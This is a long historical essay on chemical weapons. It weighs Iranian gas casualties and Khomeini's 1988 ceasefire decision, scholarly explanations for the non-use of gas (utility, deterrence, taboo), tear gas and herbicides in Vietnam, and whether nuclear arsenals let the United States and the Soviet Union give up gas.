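The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* is based on an article by H. W. Beuttel, a former US Army intelligence officer, who compared the published figures. Iran had 25,600 gas casualties by April 1988, and he thinks heavy use of gas in the last months of the war may have raised the number to 45,000. He estimates that about 2,500 of these soldiers died, although he cites another source with a figure of 5,000. He also estimates that Iran had 1,133,000 combat casualties in all, so 45,000 gas casualties would be about 4% of the total, close to the share from gas on the Western Front in the First World War.

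Other figures are far higher. An Iranian official claimed in 1996 that gas had killed 25,000 soldiers. Beuttel points out that this would mean more than half of those gassed died, a higher death rate than for land mines, and he suspects that someone typed an extra zero. Common Dreams' *When the Ayatollah Said No to Nukes* (2014) gives 20,000 killed and 100,000 severely injured, including civilians. The Wilson Center gives 100,000 as the number of people exposed to Iraqi gas, nearly 30,000 of whom were still receiving follow-up treatment three decades later. Much of the disagreement probably comes from confusing exposure with injury. Mustard gas also makes victims harder to count, because some became seriously ill only years later.

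The number of gas deaths in the 1988 offensives is especially uncertain. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the CIA estimated that between "hundreds" and "thousands" died each of four times Iraq used gas ahead of an offensive. If thousands died each time, Beuttel's total is much too low. But the CIA had no access to Iranian records, and Iran claimed only 60 dead and 4,000 wounded from gas in the June attack on Majnoon.

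Gas was not a leading cause of Iranian losses by any of these estimates. Even 100,000 injured would be less than a tenth of Beuttel's total for combat casualties. But casualty counts don't settle whether gas was decisive. It mattered in the marshes in 1984 because it stopped supplies, and it may have mattered in 1988 because it made soldiers flee.

### The case that gas was decisive

Asadzade's argument is partly military and partly political. The military part is that nerve and blood agents, together with Iraq's large advantage in numbers, made the Iranian lines collapse. American intelligence officers thought at the time that gas had played a large part. The Black Vault's *Impact and Implications of Chemical Weapons Use in the Iran-Iraq War* (2020) makes public a memorandum they produced in April 1988 on how effective it had been. On 28 April, in *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical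 Warfare* (1988), Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, told the head of the CIA of growing evidence that gas had "contributed significantly" to the victory at Faw.

Fear made the gas more effective. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had filmed the dead at Halabja and shown the film to recruits to make them hate the enemy. According to Beuttel, the film instead demoralised the recruits and gave them an exaggerated idea of what Iraqi gas could do. Troops later panicked under gas attack at Faw and Majnoon and abandoned their positions.

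The political half of the argument relies on Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who was acting commander-in-chief in 1988 and helped persuade Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, to accept the ceasefire. Rafsanjani said later that even the commanders of the Revolutionary Guards showed signs of fear after Halabja. If Iraq struck Tabriz in the same way, he said, there would be "nothing we could do about it". Saddam had also sent word through several Arab governments that unless the Iranians ended the war, he would use weapons they had never considered. Many took this to mean gas attacks on Tehran.

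Khomeini explained his decision to accept a ceasefire in a letter to senior officials in July 1988. One reason he gave was Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them. Asadzade calls this the pivotal issue in the letter.

### The case that other things mattered more

The Israeli study *Why did Ayatollah Khomeini agree to drink from the poisoned chalice?* (Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, 2012) goes through the same letter point by point and gives chemical weapons a much smaller role. Khomeini began with his commanders' admission that they could not win any time soon. He then mentioned chemical weapons while noting that Iran could not get even a tenth of the weapons that foreign powers were supplying to Iraq. Next he quoted the head of the Revolutionary Guards, who saw no prospect of victory for five years, and then only if Iran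 could raise 350 infantry brigades and obtain 2,500 tanks, 3,000 guns, 300 aircraft and 300 helicopters. In an account of the letter by the environmental organisation Bellona (2006), the commander also asked for laser and nuclear weapons. Khomeini then described state finances as "worse than zero" and said the public no longer wanted to go to the front.

This order fits the Israeli study's conclusion that military defeat was the main reason for the ceasefire and that economic and international pressure were secondary. Gas was part of the defeat, but it was one item on a long list, and Asadzade gives it more weight than Khomeini appears to have given it. The reasons that the Israeli researchers took from histories of the war do not include gas.

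Iran's public explanations were mixed too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Cites War’s ‘Unprecedented Dimensions’* (1988), President Ali Khamenei told the United Nations that the war was drawing in other countries and engulfing civilians. He cited the 290 people killed when a US warship shot down an airliner two weeks earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Accepts U.N.’s Terms on Iraq Truce* reports that the Iranian general command complained of American help for Iraq but also mentioned Iraq's recent use of chemical weapons.

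All of these witnesses had an interest in how people understood the decision. Rafsanjani had argued for the ceasefire, and a threat that nobody could counter made that position easier to defend. He released Khomeini's letter in 2006, after losing a presidential election. In 2012 the former head of the Revolutionary Guards gave the economy as the main reason and chemical weapons as an additional one, an account that drew attention away from his own forces' defeats. The letter is better evidence because Khomeini wrote it before the ceasefire, for officials who knew the facts.

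Meselson thought in 1990 that gas had at most a minor effect on the military outcome. He accepted that it could have had local effects, especially by frightening badly trained militiamen, but he considered Iran's other weaknesses far more important. The revolutionary government had executed or dismissed thousands of professional officers. Iran had far fewer usable tanks, guns and aircraft than Iraq, and it could not buy enough ammunition or spare parts. Its defence spending fell by more than half between 1984 and 1987, while Iraq's held steady. Meselson relied heavily on the small share of casualties caused by gas, which is weak evidence of how much panic it caused, and he wrote 16 years before Khomeini's letter became public.

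Iraq had other advantages by 1988. Its army had grown to about a million men, it had modernised its air force, and the United States was giving it maps and images of Iranian positions. Iran was running out of volunteers. These changes came at about the same time as Iraq's increased use of gas, so the speed of the Iraqi victories cannot show how much the gas contributed.

The American study on GulfLINK also casts doubt on the story that gas disabled the Iranian defenders' headquarters at Faw. The headquarters fell to a ground assault within 38 minutes, and the analysts thought it unlikely that Iraq had used gas there. They suggested that a fuel-air explosive, a conventional weapon with a very large blast, could have had the same effect. Their doubt applies only to the headquarters. An Iraqi general, Ra'ad al-Hamdani, later acknowledged that Iraq had used gas on the peninsula and said that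 the wind blew some of it back over Iraqi lines.

### Battles, cities and protected armies

People who call gas decisive in this war may mean that it won battles, that it forced a government to give in by threatening its cities, or that it would have worked against any army. The evidence differs for each claim.

Gas helped Iraq stop Iranian attacks in 1983 and 1984, and it probably hastened the Iranian collapse in 1988. But Iraq lost Faw in 1986 despite using gas more heavily than ever before. The difference when Iraq retook Faw in 1988 was that its army had become much stronger and Iran's much weaker. Iraq might well have retaken Faw without gas, although perhaps not in 36 hours.

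The evidence that gas coerced Iran's government is weaker and comes mainly from Rafsanjani. Khomeini brought up chemical weapons when explaining why his army could not win, so his letter is better evidence of what gas did at the front than of fear for the cities. Iran also fought on for four months after Halabja and gave in only once its front had collapsed, which suggests that the threat wasn't enough by itself. In April 1988, Allen judged that the chance of chemical attacks on cities was "small but growing". Still, visitors to Tehran that year met residents who feared a chemical missile more than high explosives. Iran's leaders, who had already lost on the battlefield, had good reason to take the threat seriously. It was most likely one of several reasons they settled in July instead of later.

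The threat was also stronger because Iran could not match it. Iran began a chemical weapons programme in 1983, but defence experts told the Los Angeles Times that its stock was a small fraction of Iraq's and that this was a key reason it did not seriously retaliate. Common Dreams instead attributes this restraint to a religious ruling by Khomeini against chemical weapons. The Wilson Center doubts this, since nobody has published the ruling and Iranian mustard gas shells and bombs turned up in Libya in 2011 and 2012. An American assessment on GulfLINK (1990) concluded that Iran used gas late in the war, though never as extensively or successfully as Iraq, but UN investigators found no conclusive proof. On any of these accounts, Iraq had little reason to fear chemical retaliation.

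The war does not show that gas would have worked against a well-protected army, because Iranian troops "remained poorly protected" throughout, according to The Trench's study of Iran's defensive preparations. Iran bought protective equipment abroad but never enough, and many soldiers became casualties because stubble kept their masks from sealing. If anything, the war supports the view that protection defeats gas. The CIA listed Iranian preparedness among the reasons gas was less effective in 1986, and Asadzade gives the same reason for Iraq's turn to civilian targets.

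### What the case does to the low-utility argument

Andrew Rathmell wrote in a 1990 article (condensed on GulfLINK, 1996) that Iraq had shown the belief that chemical weapons have little military use to be "a Eurocentric view". He agreed that the same weight of explosives would probably have caused more casualties than gas. But he thought gas had kept Iran from massing troops for a long-planned final offensive and had often ruined the morale of unprotected men. Iraq also used gas against Kurdish guerrillas in late 1988 and drove them out of their territory, which he said had not happened in decades.

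Rathmell is right that gas can be valuable to some states, and much of this war is evidence against the claim that it is useless in general. But the first premise of the sceptical argument concerns only the great powers, whose likely opponents had masks and suits and could retaliate, so the war has little bearing on it. The war does show that studies of battlefield casualties can miss how a weapon affects a government's decisions.

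The war fits less well with the second premise, that low utility helped to bring about the ban. States that had seen gas work also signed the CWC, including Iran. In October 1988 Rafsanjani called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bombs" and told army commanders that Iran should at least consider them for its defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Yet Iran joined the convention in 1997 and disclosed its old programme, saying it had destroyed its mustard gas between 1990 and 1992. Iran may no longer have needed the weapons, because UN inspectors had been dismantling Iraq's arsenal since 1991, but its leaders can hardly have thought that gas didn't work.

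### Effects on the treaty negotiations

Governments did little to punish Iraq during the war. Iran and Iraq both belonged to the Geneva Protocol, but the treaty had no inspectors, so the UN secretary-general had to send teams of specialists to investigate serious complaints, once each in 1984, 1986 and 1987 and three times in 1988. The first team confirmed that Iranians had been victims of chemical weapons. The Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until March 1986, and then only in a statement, which carries less legal weight than a resolution. Many Western governments wanted Iraq to hold back revolutionary Iran. The CIA expected Iraq to go on using gas because the political consequences had been so minor. Western restrictions on the sale of chemicals came too late to stop Iraq's programme.

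The war gave other states a reason to want chemical weapons. Carus (1988), in *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East*, counted six countries in the region that could wage chemical war. A decade earlier, only two had more than limited capabilities. He blamed Iraq's example for the increase. In August 1988, arms control experts told the Los Angeles Times that they feared poorer countries would conclude that gas was cheap and effective.

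The same fear made a ban more urgent. One diplomat told the newspaper that the only good to come of the gas attacks was that a ban might move up the disarmament agenda. That month the Security Council unanimously condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war and asked governments to halt exports of chemicals used to make them. In May 1990 Meselson said the negotiations in Geneva were at an advanced stage.

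However, Iraq's war with Iran did not bring the treaty talks to a conclusion. The Trench (2018) gives more credit to the end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War. Better relations allowed Washington and Moscow to compromise over their own chemical weapons, but also made a worldwide treaty seem less urgent, because each side feared the other's arsenal less. The Gulf War restored the pressure because this time American and European soldiers had to prepare for Iraqi gas.

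## Were chemical weapons banned because they were of little use?

Scholars give four main explanations for why armies have rarely used gas since 1918. Each implies something different about when an army would use gas and what its leaders would say about it in private.

Meselson and Devereaux both defend the utility explanation, which holds that commanders avoid gas because their other weapons work better. If this is right, we would expect staff officers to advise against gas on practical grounds, and armies to still use it against people without masks. Mattox leans the same way. He thinks the great powers may have decided that gas is more trouble than it is worth, and that moral scruples are perhaps not the main reason they avoid it.

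According to the deterrence explanation, commanders may consider gas useful but fear retaliation in kind. If this is right, we would expect rivals to threaten one another openly, and a state to feel free to use gas against any enemy that has none.

The taboo explanation comes mainly from the political scientist Richard Price. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and in a book two years later, he traced how governments came to regard gas as a sign of "uncivilized" conduct. If the taboo influences states, they should sometimes forgo gas even when it would help them and the enemy could not retaliate. States that do use gas should deny it.

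Jeffrey Legro, in his book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), attributed the restraint to the culture of military organisations. He argued that armed forces have settled ideas about how to fight and neglect weapons that do not fit those ideas. They might then be unprepared for gas warfare even where gas would be useful, regardless of the law or the enemy's stocks of gas.

### The Second World War

The European powers had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, were fighting for survival, and broke most other limits on warfare. Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps. Yet neither side used gas on European battlefields, which makes this war the main test of the four explanations.

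When Germany began to bombard England with V-1 flying bombs in 1944, Prime Minister Churchill asked his Joint Planning Staff whether gas would help against the launches. According to Meselson, the planners replied that gas was "unlikely to be any more effective than bombing with high explosives". Churchill had few scruples about gas. In 1919 he had complained of other people's "squeamishness" about it, and in 1940 he built up a stock to use against a German landing, according to AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare*, a hobbyist's account. The episode fits the utility explanation, since a leader was willing to use gas and his staff saw no likely advantage in it. But the reply concerned only one kind of target, and British planners had earlier intended to use gas against captured ports.

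Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, likewise told British interrogators at the end of the war that the Germans had not considered gas a useful weapon compared with other munitions. In a 1949 report for the US Army, he wrote that filling the V-weapons with gas would have caused fewer casualties than explosives did, because the British were so well protected.

Meselson concludes that the first constraint was military scepticism about gas, which kept interest in starting a gas war low whatever the enemy threatened. He accepts that threats of retaliation also played a part. Churchill announced a policy of retaliation in kind in 1942, and Roosevelt did the same in 1943. Both spoke of massive attacks on or near population centres rather than gas at the front. A German general who thought gas nearly worthless against soldiers could therefore still have a good reason not to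 use it first.

Ochsner seems to have thought this. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (Allison and Herzog, 2019) quotes his explanation of why Germany did not use gas against the Normandy landings. He wrote that Allied air superiority was by then so great that starting a gas war "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland", apart from what he called the moral and political aspects. Ochsner's testimony thus supports both the utility and the deterrence explanations. He was also writing for his former enemies, which gave him a reason to present German restraint as sober professional judgement.

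Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation does much to explain why gas went unused in World War II. He points out on ACOUP that terror bombing began on the first day of the war and that every major power soon escalated as far as it could. He cannot imagine Stalin, with German armies outside Moscow, giving up a war-winning weapon out of caution or conscience. But the German army had masks and gas too, so Stalin could expect little benefit from using gas and a good deal of harm in return. Low utility and deterrence would both have led him to hold back, so we can't tell from his restraint which mattered more.

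Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), draw a different conclusion from the same brutality. Fear of retaliation did not stop governments from burning cities or sinking merchant ships. If it did stop them from using gas, they must already have seen gas as different from other weapons. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to the taboo, and argue that deterrence worked only because the taboo had made using gas a momentous step.

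They also report that the main studies of the war agree on three causes. Both sides had warned of retaliation, governments and the public abhorred gas (a feeling the Geneva Protocol reinforced), and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Legro's theory accounts for the lack of readiness, but the law probably contributed to it too. Price cites a study published by the US Army's Chemical Corps in 1956, which found that legal restraints were partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave to chemical weapons.

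### Asia and the wars after 1945

Japan's use of gas from 1938 to 1942 against Chinese forces, which at first had no masks and could not retaliate with gas, fits both the utility and the deterrence explanations. It fits the taboo explanation only with the extra assumption that the prohibition was always weaker outside what Europeans regarded as the civilised world. Price has some evidence for this. Foreign governments ignored reports of gas in China. But in 1936, after newspapers reported that government forces in the Spanish Civil War had used tear gas, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences if either side used gas, even in reprisal. However, the extra assumption makes the taboo explanation hard to test, because its defenders can say that many violations happened where the taboo was weaker.

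American restraint towards Japan is better evidence for a taboo. According to Price and Tannenwald, gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. Japan could have done little to American cities with its own gas, but it could have used more of it on America's Chinese allies, so Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying that the United States faced no threat of retaliation. Even so, low usefulness is a poor explanation for American restraint unless the Japanese defenders had good masks.

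Price adds that some of the American restraints were weakening by the end of the war. Roosevelt, who firmly opposed using gas, died in April 1945. Propaganda that demonised the Japanese had made gas more acceptable to much of the American public. The war ended four months after Roosevelt's death, so nobody knows how long the restraint would have lasted without him.

Price and Tannenwald also list later wars in which a strong state did not use lethal gas against an enemy that could not have retaliated with it, including Korea, Vietnam and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. Devereaux's point that strong armies can defeat weak ones without gas is less convincing for Indochina, where the French lost. Iraq's success with gas against Kurdish guerrillas in 1988 suggests it might have helped in such wars. Price and Tannenwald's list includes the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, but Devereaux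 believes Soviet forces may have used gas there to terrorise civilians. Price says nobody has substantiated the allegation.

### A statistical test of the taboo

In a 2019 statistical study, Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar found that norms explained the non-use of chemical weapons better than deterrence did. They studied twentieth-century wars between states, comparing cases in which a state with chemical weapons used them with cases in which it did not. Each observation covered one state's conduct towards one opponent in one year, so a war between two countries gave two observations for every year it lasted. The data on the use of gas came from James Morrow and Hyeran Jo's dataset on compliance with the laws of war. The variables included national power, alliances and democracy, as well as two measures of the strength of the norm against gas, both of which the researchers called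 experimental.

Allison and Herzog replied in the same journal, the Nonproliferation Review, that the article had misread the data. Kovačević and his colleagues had written of 222 cases of chemical weapons use between 1900 and 2000, but the 222 entries were pairs of countries at war, and the dataset recorded no violation in 173 of them. The data also stopped in 1990, so they left out the Gulf War. Only 29 pairs met the article's own threshold for use, and six of those involved biological weapons, dum-dum bullets or other things that were not gas.

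This left 23 cases from four wars, with 18 from the First World War. The only two after 1945 were Iraq's use of gas against Iran and Iran's use of it against Iraq, and the second is disputed.

Allison and Herzog also object that the test leaves out military utility. It assumes that any state with gas would use it unless a threat or a taboo stopped it, but a state may see nothing to gain from using gas. Like Devereaux, they think gas is poorly suited to fighting modern, mobile armies. In their view, gas was essentially obsolete in wars between states decades before the CWC came into force, so the treaty can hardly have caused the decline.

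They then made their own list of verified first uses from 1900 to 2019. It counts each belligerent once per conflict, so that one decision by an alliance does not appear as several. The list shows that use between states was always rare, but use within states has continued into this century. A strong taboo should protect rebels and civilians too, whereas low usefulness would not, because people in civil wars seldom have masks and cannot easily move away.

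These objections are serious enough to set the 2019 result aside. Statistical methods can establish little from 23 cases in four wars, especially when most come from one war in which allies acted together. Several possible causes also changed over the same decades, as the norm grew stronger, masks improved and armies became more mobile. But the shortage of cases makes it just as hard to show statistically that utility was the cause. Allison and Herzog do not claim to have shown this. They expect the reasons for restraint to vary from case to case, and both sides recommend detailed case studies.

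### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

Susan Martin had already published such a study, *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons* (Martin, 2016), which used government records to examine American decisions about herbicides and irritants such as CS tear gas in the Vietnam War. The United States had by then signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, as a published correction to her article makes clear. American officials still accepted the ban on first use as customary law and argued that herbicides and irritants fell outside it.

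President Kennedy approved a limited trial of defoliants in November 1961, partly to find out how well they worked and how much political damage they would cause. Destroying food crops was more controversial, and he did not approve a trial of it until October 1962. By 1971 American aircraft had sprayed almost 77 million litres of herbicide. Use fell after 1968 as the United States reduced its forces. Opposition to the war and to spraying grew, and in 1969 researchers published evidence that Agent Orange, one of the herbicides, endangered human health.

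American and South Vietnamese forces first used irritants in combat in late 1964, in operations to rescue American prisoners. In March 1965 a press report about them caused an outcry in the United States and abroad, and the Johnson administration temporarily stopped their use. That September an American officer, Leon Utter, used an irritant without permission where civilians were mixed in with enemy fighters. The press presented this as humane, and the political mood changed. By December senior commanders could use irritants at their discretion. By mid-1969 the total had reached 13.7 million pounds (about 6,200 tonnes) of the irritant CS.

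Troops mostly used CS to clear tunnels and bunkers and to make ordinary weapons deadlier, rather than to spare civilians. *Chemical Warfare during the Vietnam War*, a history of the American programme, describes the same change from a humanitarian purpose to a lethal one.

Martin concludes that military utility was the dominant factor. Officials weighed what the chemicals could achieve against the political damage of using them, and the norm against chemical weapons added to that damage. She thinks the norm also had some independent influence, because officials treated these weapons as different from others and thought senior leaders had to consider their use. But they consistently argued that the United States should use a weapon if it was useful. In her view, they didn't use lethal gas because it had no utility in a limited war, in which their priority was to keep China and the Soviet Union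 from intervening.

Bonds gives the norm a larger role in *Hegemony and Humanitarian Norms*. He argues that when American policy departed from humanitarian norms, officials had to do "legitimating work" to keep the consent of the public and other countries. This is compatible with Martin's findings. The need to justify irritants shaped what officials said about them and delayed their use for several months, but did not prevent it.

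Martin expects critics to call Vietnam an easy case for her argument, since the United States was at war and did use the chemicals. She answers that officials argued intensely over herbicides, so she can compare their reasons. She also considers the objection that officials might have written about costs and benefits in government papers whatever their real motives. She replies that they could write in moral terms when they wanted to. For example, a 1958 policy paper ruled out preventive war against the communist powers as unacceptable.

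Her account of lethal gas is less secure because she counts the likely reactions of other states as part of a weapon's strategic utility. If those states would have reacted strongly because of the taboo, then the taboo caused some of what she counts as low utility. Vietnam therefore shows that a norm gives way to military advantage in cases it does not clearly cover, but not what would have happened if lethal gas had promised an equally large advantage.

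### Did the taboo make gas look useless?

The two explanations may be linked in another way. If governments find a weapon repugnant, they spend less on it and train fewer troops to use it. Their officers then judge it a poor weapon, and that judgement looks like a purely military reason to avoid it.

Price and Tannenwald argue that moral and legal opposition kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon before the Second World War, and that without this opposition gas would possibly, or even probably, have become an ordinary part of warfare. According to History News Network, experts on gas after the First World War expected people to come to accept it as they had accepted bayonets, bullets and bombs. In a 2013 blog post, Price wrote that gas had never lived up to its catastrophic reputation partly because of the taboo against using it.

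The low priority of gas in German rearmament supports a modest version of this argument, because German officers who compared gas with explosives in 1939 were comparing a neglected weapon with a favoured one. Over the century, though, gas did not lack money or attention. Meselson reports that since 1915 chemists in several countries have screened hundreds of thousands of substances for use as weapons, and that by 1990 they had found nothing better than the nerve and blister agents already in stock. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tons. On ACOUP, Devereaux describes their Cold War programmes as a long search for an effective way to use gas against each other, which both sides seem to have given up as fruitless.

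The taboo did not stop any of this work. It may help to explain why armies were unready in 1939, but not why gas does so little to protected troops, since a good mask and suit keep it out whatever people think of its morality.

Price and Tannenwald also reject the idea that the taboo arose because gas was of little use. They argue that soldiers have never all agreed that gas is useless and that military establishments have often assessed it favourably. But the low-utility explanation doesn't require all soldiers to agree, because a government can give up a weapon more easily if most of its officers think little of it, even if the chemical branch disagrees.

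Low utility may in turn have protected the taboo. M. W. Royse, who wrote about the law of aerial bombing, proposed in 1928 that the rules of war restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Governments give up little by obeying a rule against a weapon of little use, so they are seldom tempted to break it. Under pressure, however, governments have broken such rules. France at first refused to use phosgene shells in the First World War, and allowed them only when its position at Verdun looked critical in February 1916.

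Price concedes that the taboo owes much to luck, and he shows how the lack of gas warfare in the Second World War later strengthened it. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, a speaker said that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't. If German officers held back partly because they thought gas was a poor weapon, then people later treated a military decision as evidence of a moral rule.

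### Not using gas and agreeing to give it up

A government that decides not to use gas in one war can still use it in the next, but a government that signs a disarmament treaty gives up that option in exchange for its rivals doing the same. Its reasons for signing can therefore be quite different from its reasons for not using gas in a particular war.

In 1925 many people wanted to ban gas because they thought it would be far too effective. Price calls fear of catastrophic aerial gas attacks on cities a key reason for the Geneva Protocol. Supporters of chemical weapons had helped spread this fear. In March 1921 the New York Times claimed in a headline that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched, a story based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service. The exaggeration backfired, and by 1926 members of the Service were playing down the danger, while the president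 of the American Chemical Society was blaming public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda. Armies had not deliberately gassed civilians in the First World War, which, according to a review of Price's book in War on the Rocks, added to the belief that civilians would be defenceless.

The American government also recognised that it "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage" under a ban, yet it pressed for one at conferences in Washington in 1921–22 and in Geneva in 1925. This is direct evidence against the idea that states agree to ban only weapons they consider useless. But the Geneva Protocol in effect ruled out only first use, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975, so it was not bound by the treaty for the first fifty years.

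Low utility explains the Chemical Weapons Convention much better. Devereaux compares it with the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China and India refused to join the landmine treaty, and most of the largest military powers have also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. Yet these states were willing to give up gas. When he wrote in 2020, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia claimed to have destroyed all of its. They were also dismantling or converting the factories that made it, which would take a long time to replace in a war. Devereaux infers that they did not expect to need gas again.

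His comparison makes it very likely that low utility helped bring about the ban, but it doesn't rule out other causes. People had condemned gas for much longer than landmines, so stigma may also explain why governments treated the two differently. The strongest powers also had nuclear weapons, which may have made gas easier to give up.

Devereaux goes further, writing that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless". This makes low utility a necessary condition for any ban. The American position in 1925 is a partial counterexample, and Charlotte Grech-Madin's research on attacks on water supplies, described in The World (2021), may provide another. Both sides in the Second World War routinely attacked water sources, and a British air offensive against German dams killed 1,600 civilians. A taboo against such attacks developed later, and Grech-Madin argues that it came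 from human rights advocacy, not from any decline in their tactical value. Her case shows that states can restrain themselves even at some military disadvantage. However, the taboo covers a method of war, and states that respect it have not had to destroy any weapons, so the case does not show that states will disarm at such a disadvantage.

Low usefulness is also not enough to bring about a ban. Devereaux compares gas with zeppelin bombers, which also failed as weapons, but armies stopped building zeppelins without a ban. Governments would not have negotiated for years over gas, or admitted inspectors to their chemical plants, if they had thought it useless to everyone. Iraq had just shown that gas could still be very useful against a poorly protected enemy. The strongest powers would lose little by giving up their own gas, and they had good reason to want weaker states to give up theirs.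 Devereaux acknowledges that great powers may enforce a ban on smaller states once they no longer find a weapon useful themselves.

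## Did nuclear weapons make chemical arsenals dispensable?

The states that gave up the largest chemical arsenals under the CWC, Russia and the United States, also had the largest nuclear arsenals. According to the substitution argument, they could give up their chemical weapons because they had nuclear ones. During the Cold War, a chemical arsenal was supposed to deter an enemy from using gas and, if that failed, to offset any advantage the enemy gained from it. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten a gas attacker with something far worse. If the attacker believes the threat, the state loses little by scrapping its chemical weapons.

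An attacker may not believe a threat to answer gas with nuclear weapons. A nuclear reply to a limited gas attack could start a nuclear war, which would harm the defender far more than the gas did. American officials argued about this in 1969, in papers that are now public.

### Nixon's decision in 1969

The United States then held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, summarised the options for President Richard Nixon's officials. Every agency supported a policy of never using lethal gas first. The open question was whether to keep gas for retaliation or to have only research and defensive equipment.

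One argument in the summary against keeping gas was that nuclear weapons and other military means were enough to deter a chemical attack. Another was that the nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no gas, presumably because the enemy would know that the president could not choose the milder response of using gas. The arguments for keeping gas were that it allowed a response between conventional and nuclear war, and that retaliating with it would force the attackers to fight in masks and suits, as their own attack had forced the Americans to do. The staff noted, however, that the attackers might have to wear them anyway.

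The *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set out the same choice for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. They said that without gas, "we would be relying upon nuclear weapons" and on the enemy's uncertainty about what America could do.

Nixon kept the US chemical arsenal. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) set the aim of the chemical programme as deterring other countries from using gas and retaliating if deterrence failed. Nixon also repeated an existing pledge not to use lethal gas first and extended it to incapacitating chemicals. Devereaux's statement on ACOUP that Nixon took chemical weapons off the table that year with a policy of no first use therefore overstates the change.

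Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely, and nuclear weapons were part of the recorded reasoning. The staff summary found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", partly because they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also unreliable and too slow for retaliation. No agency wanted to keep them, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The substitution argument therefore fits the decision on biological weapons much better than the one on chemical weapons.

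Nixon gave the public other reasons. His written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) warned that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. In his spoken *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he called the use of chemical weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. But a president announcing a step towards peace was unlikely to credit it to nuclear weapons, so the omission is weak evidence of his motives. The secret summary is better evidence of what officials considered.

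Nuclear weapons made a large chemical build-up seem unnecessary to the United States two decades before it was willing to give up gas entirely. According to Kissinger's talking points, preparing to respond in full to a large Soviet chemical attack would have meant at least tripling the stocks overseas, at a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion or more. Only the Joint Chiefs had favoured this. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it redundant, "since nuclears cannot be ignored in such an equation".

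### Why the nuclear powers kept their gas

In the mid-1970s American officials reviewed the question again in the *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group*. They wrote that, compared with gas, nuclear weapons "may or may not be as credible a deterrent" to chemical warfare. They worried most about a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, where NATO troops, unlike Soviet troops, were not well equipped for gas. The US Army had protective clothing liners for less than half its forces. Adequate defences would cost $560 million to $720 million and would not be complete until the mid-1980s.

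The group warned that unless NATO fixed these weaknesses, its only effective answer to a large gas attack might be tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. These officials saw having to use nuclear weapons as a danger, and they valued gas because it gave the president a non-nuclear reply. The substitution argument, by contrast, treats the nuclear option as a reason to give up gas. Another National Security Council staff paper called chemical weapons "essentially tactical". Nuclear weapons could threaten an enemy's cities, but they were a poor replacement for gas on a battlefield where the defender still hoped to avoid nuclear war.

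The size of the American stock makes the commitment to gas look greater than it was. The group counted about 22,400 tons of agent, excluding any that was excess or due for disposal. That was more than the 18,000 to 20,000 tons the Joint Chiefs had earlier said they needed. But almost half was in bulk containers that the army could not have turned into usable munitions in time. Only 2% was in West Germany, enough for four to seven American divisions for about a week. The group added that nobody at a higher level had ever defined what the chemical posture should be, so some of the arsenal probably survived through inertia.

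However, inertia doesn't explain everything. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the older chemical weapons but also allowed the armed forces to acquire new ones. Production resumed in 1987, when the United States had been a nuclear power for 42 years.

Soviet thinking is harder to establish. Devereaux, who says he doesn't read Russian, reports on ACOUP that Soviet doctrine treated gas as a stopgap for when tactical nuclear weapons were unavailable. If so, Soviet planners saw the two as substitutes and preferred nuclear weapons. But the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) describes Soviet plans from the 1960s to use nerve gas extensively in an invasion of Europe because it would leave important infrastructure intact, which a nuclear weapon could not have done.

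### From partial cuts to full renunciation

In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the United Nations that the United States would destroy 98% of its chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty banning them, if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the last 2% until every state able to make such weapons had joined. In June 1990 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. That agreement never came into force, but the CWC later required members to destroy all their chemical weapons.

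The two governments had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, yet both still wanted to keep some gas in reserve as long as other countries might have it. Neither would have needed that reserve if nuclear weapons had made gas dispensable.

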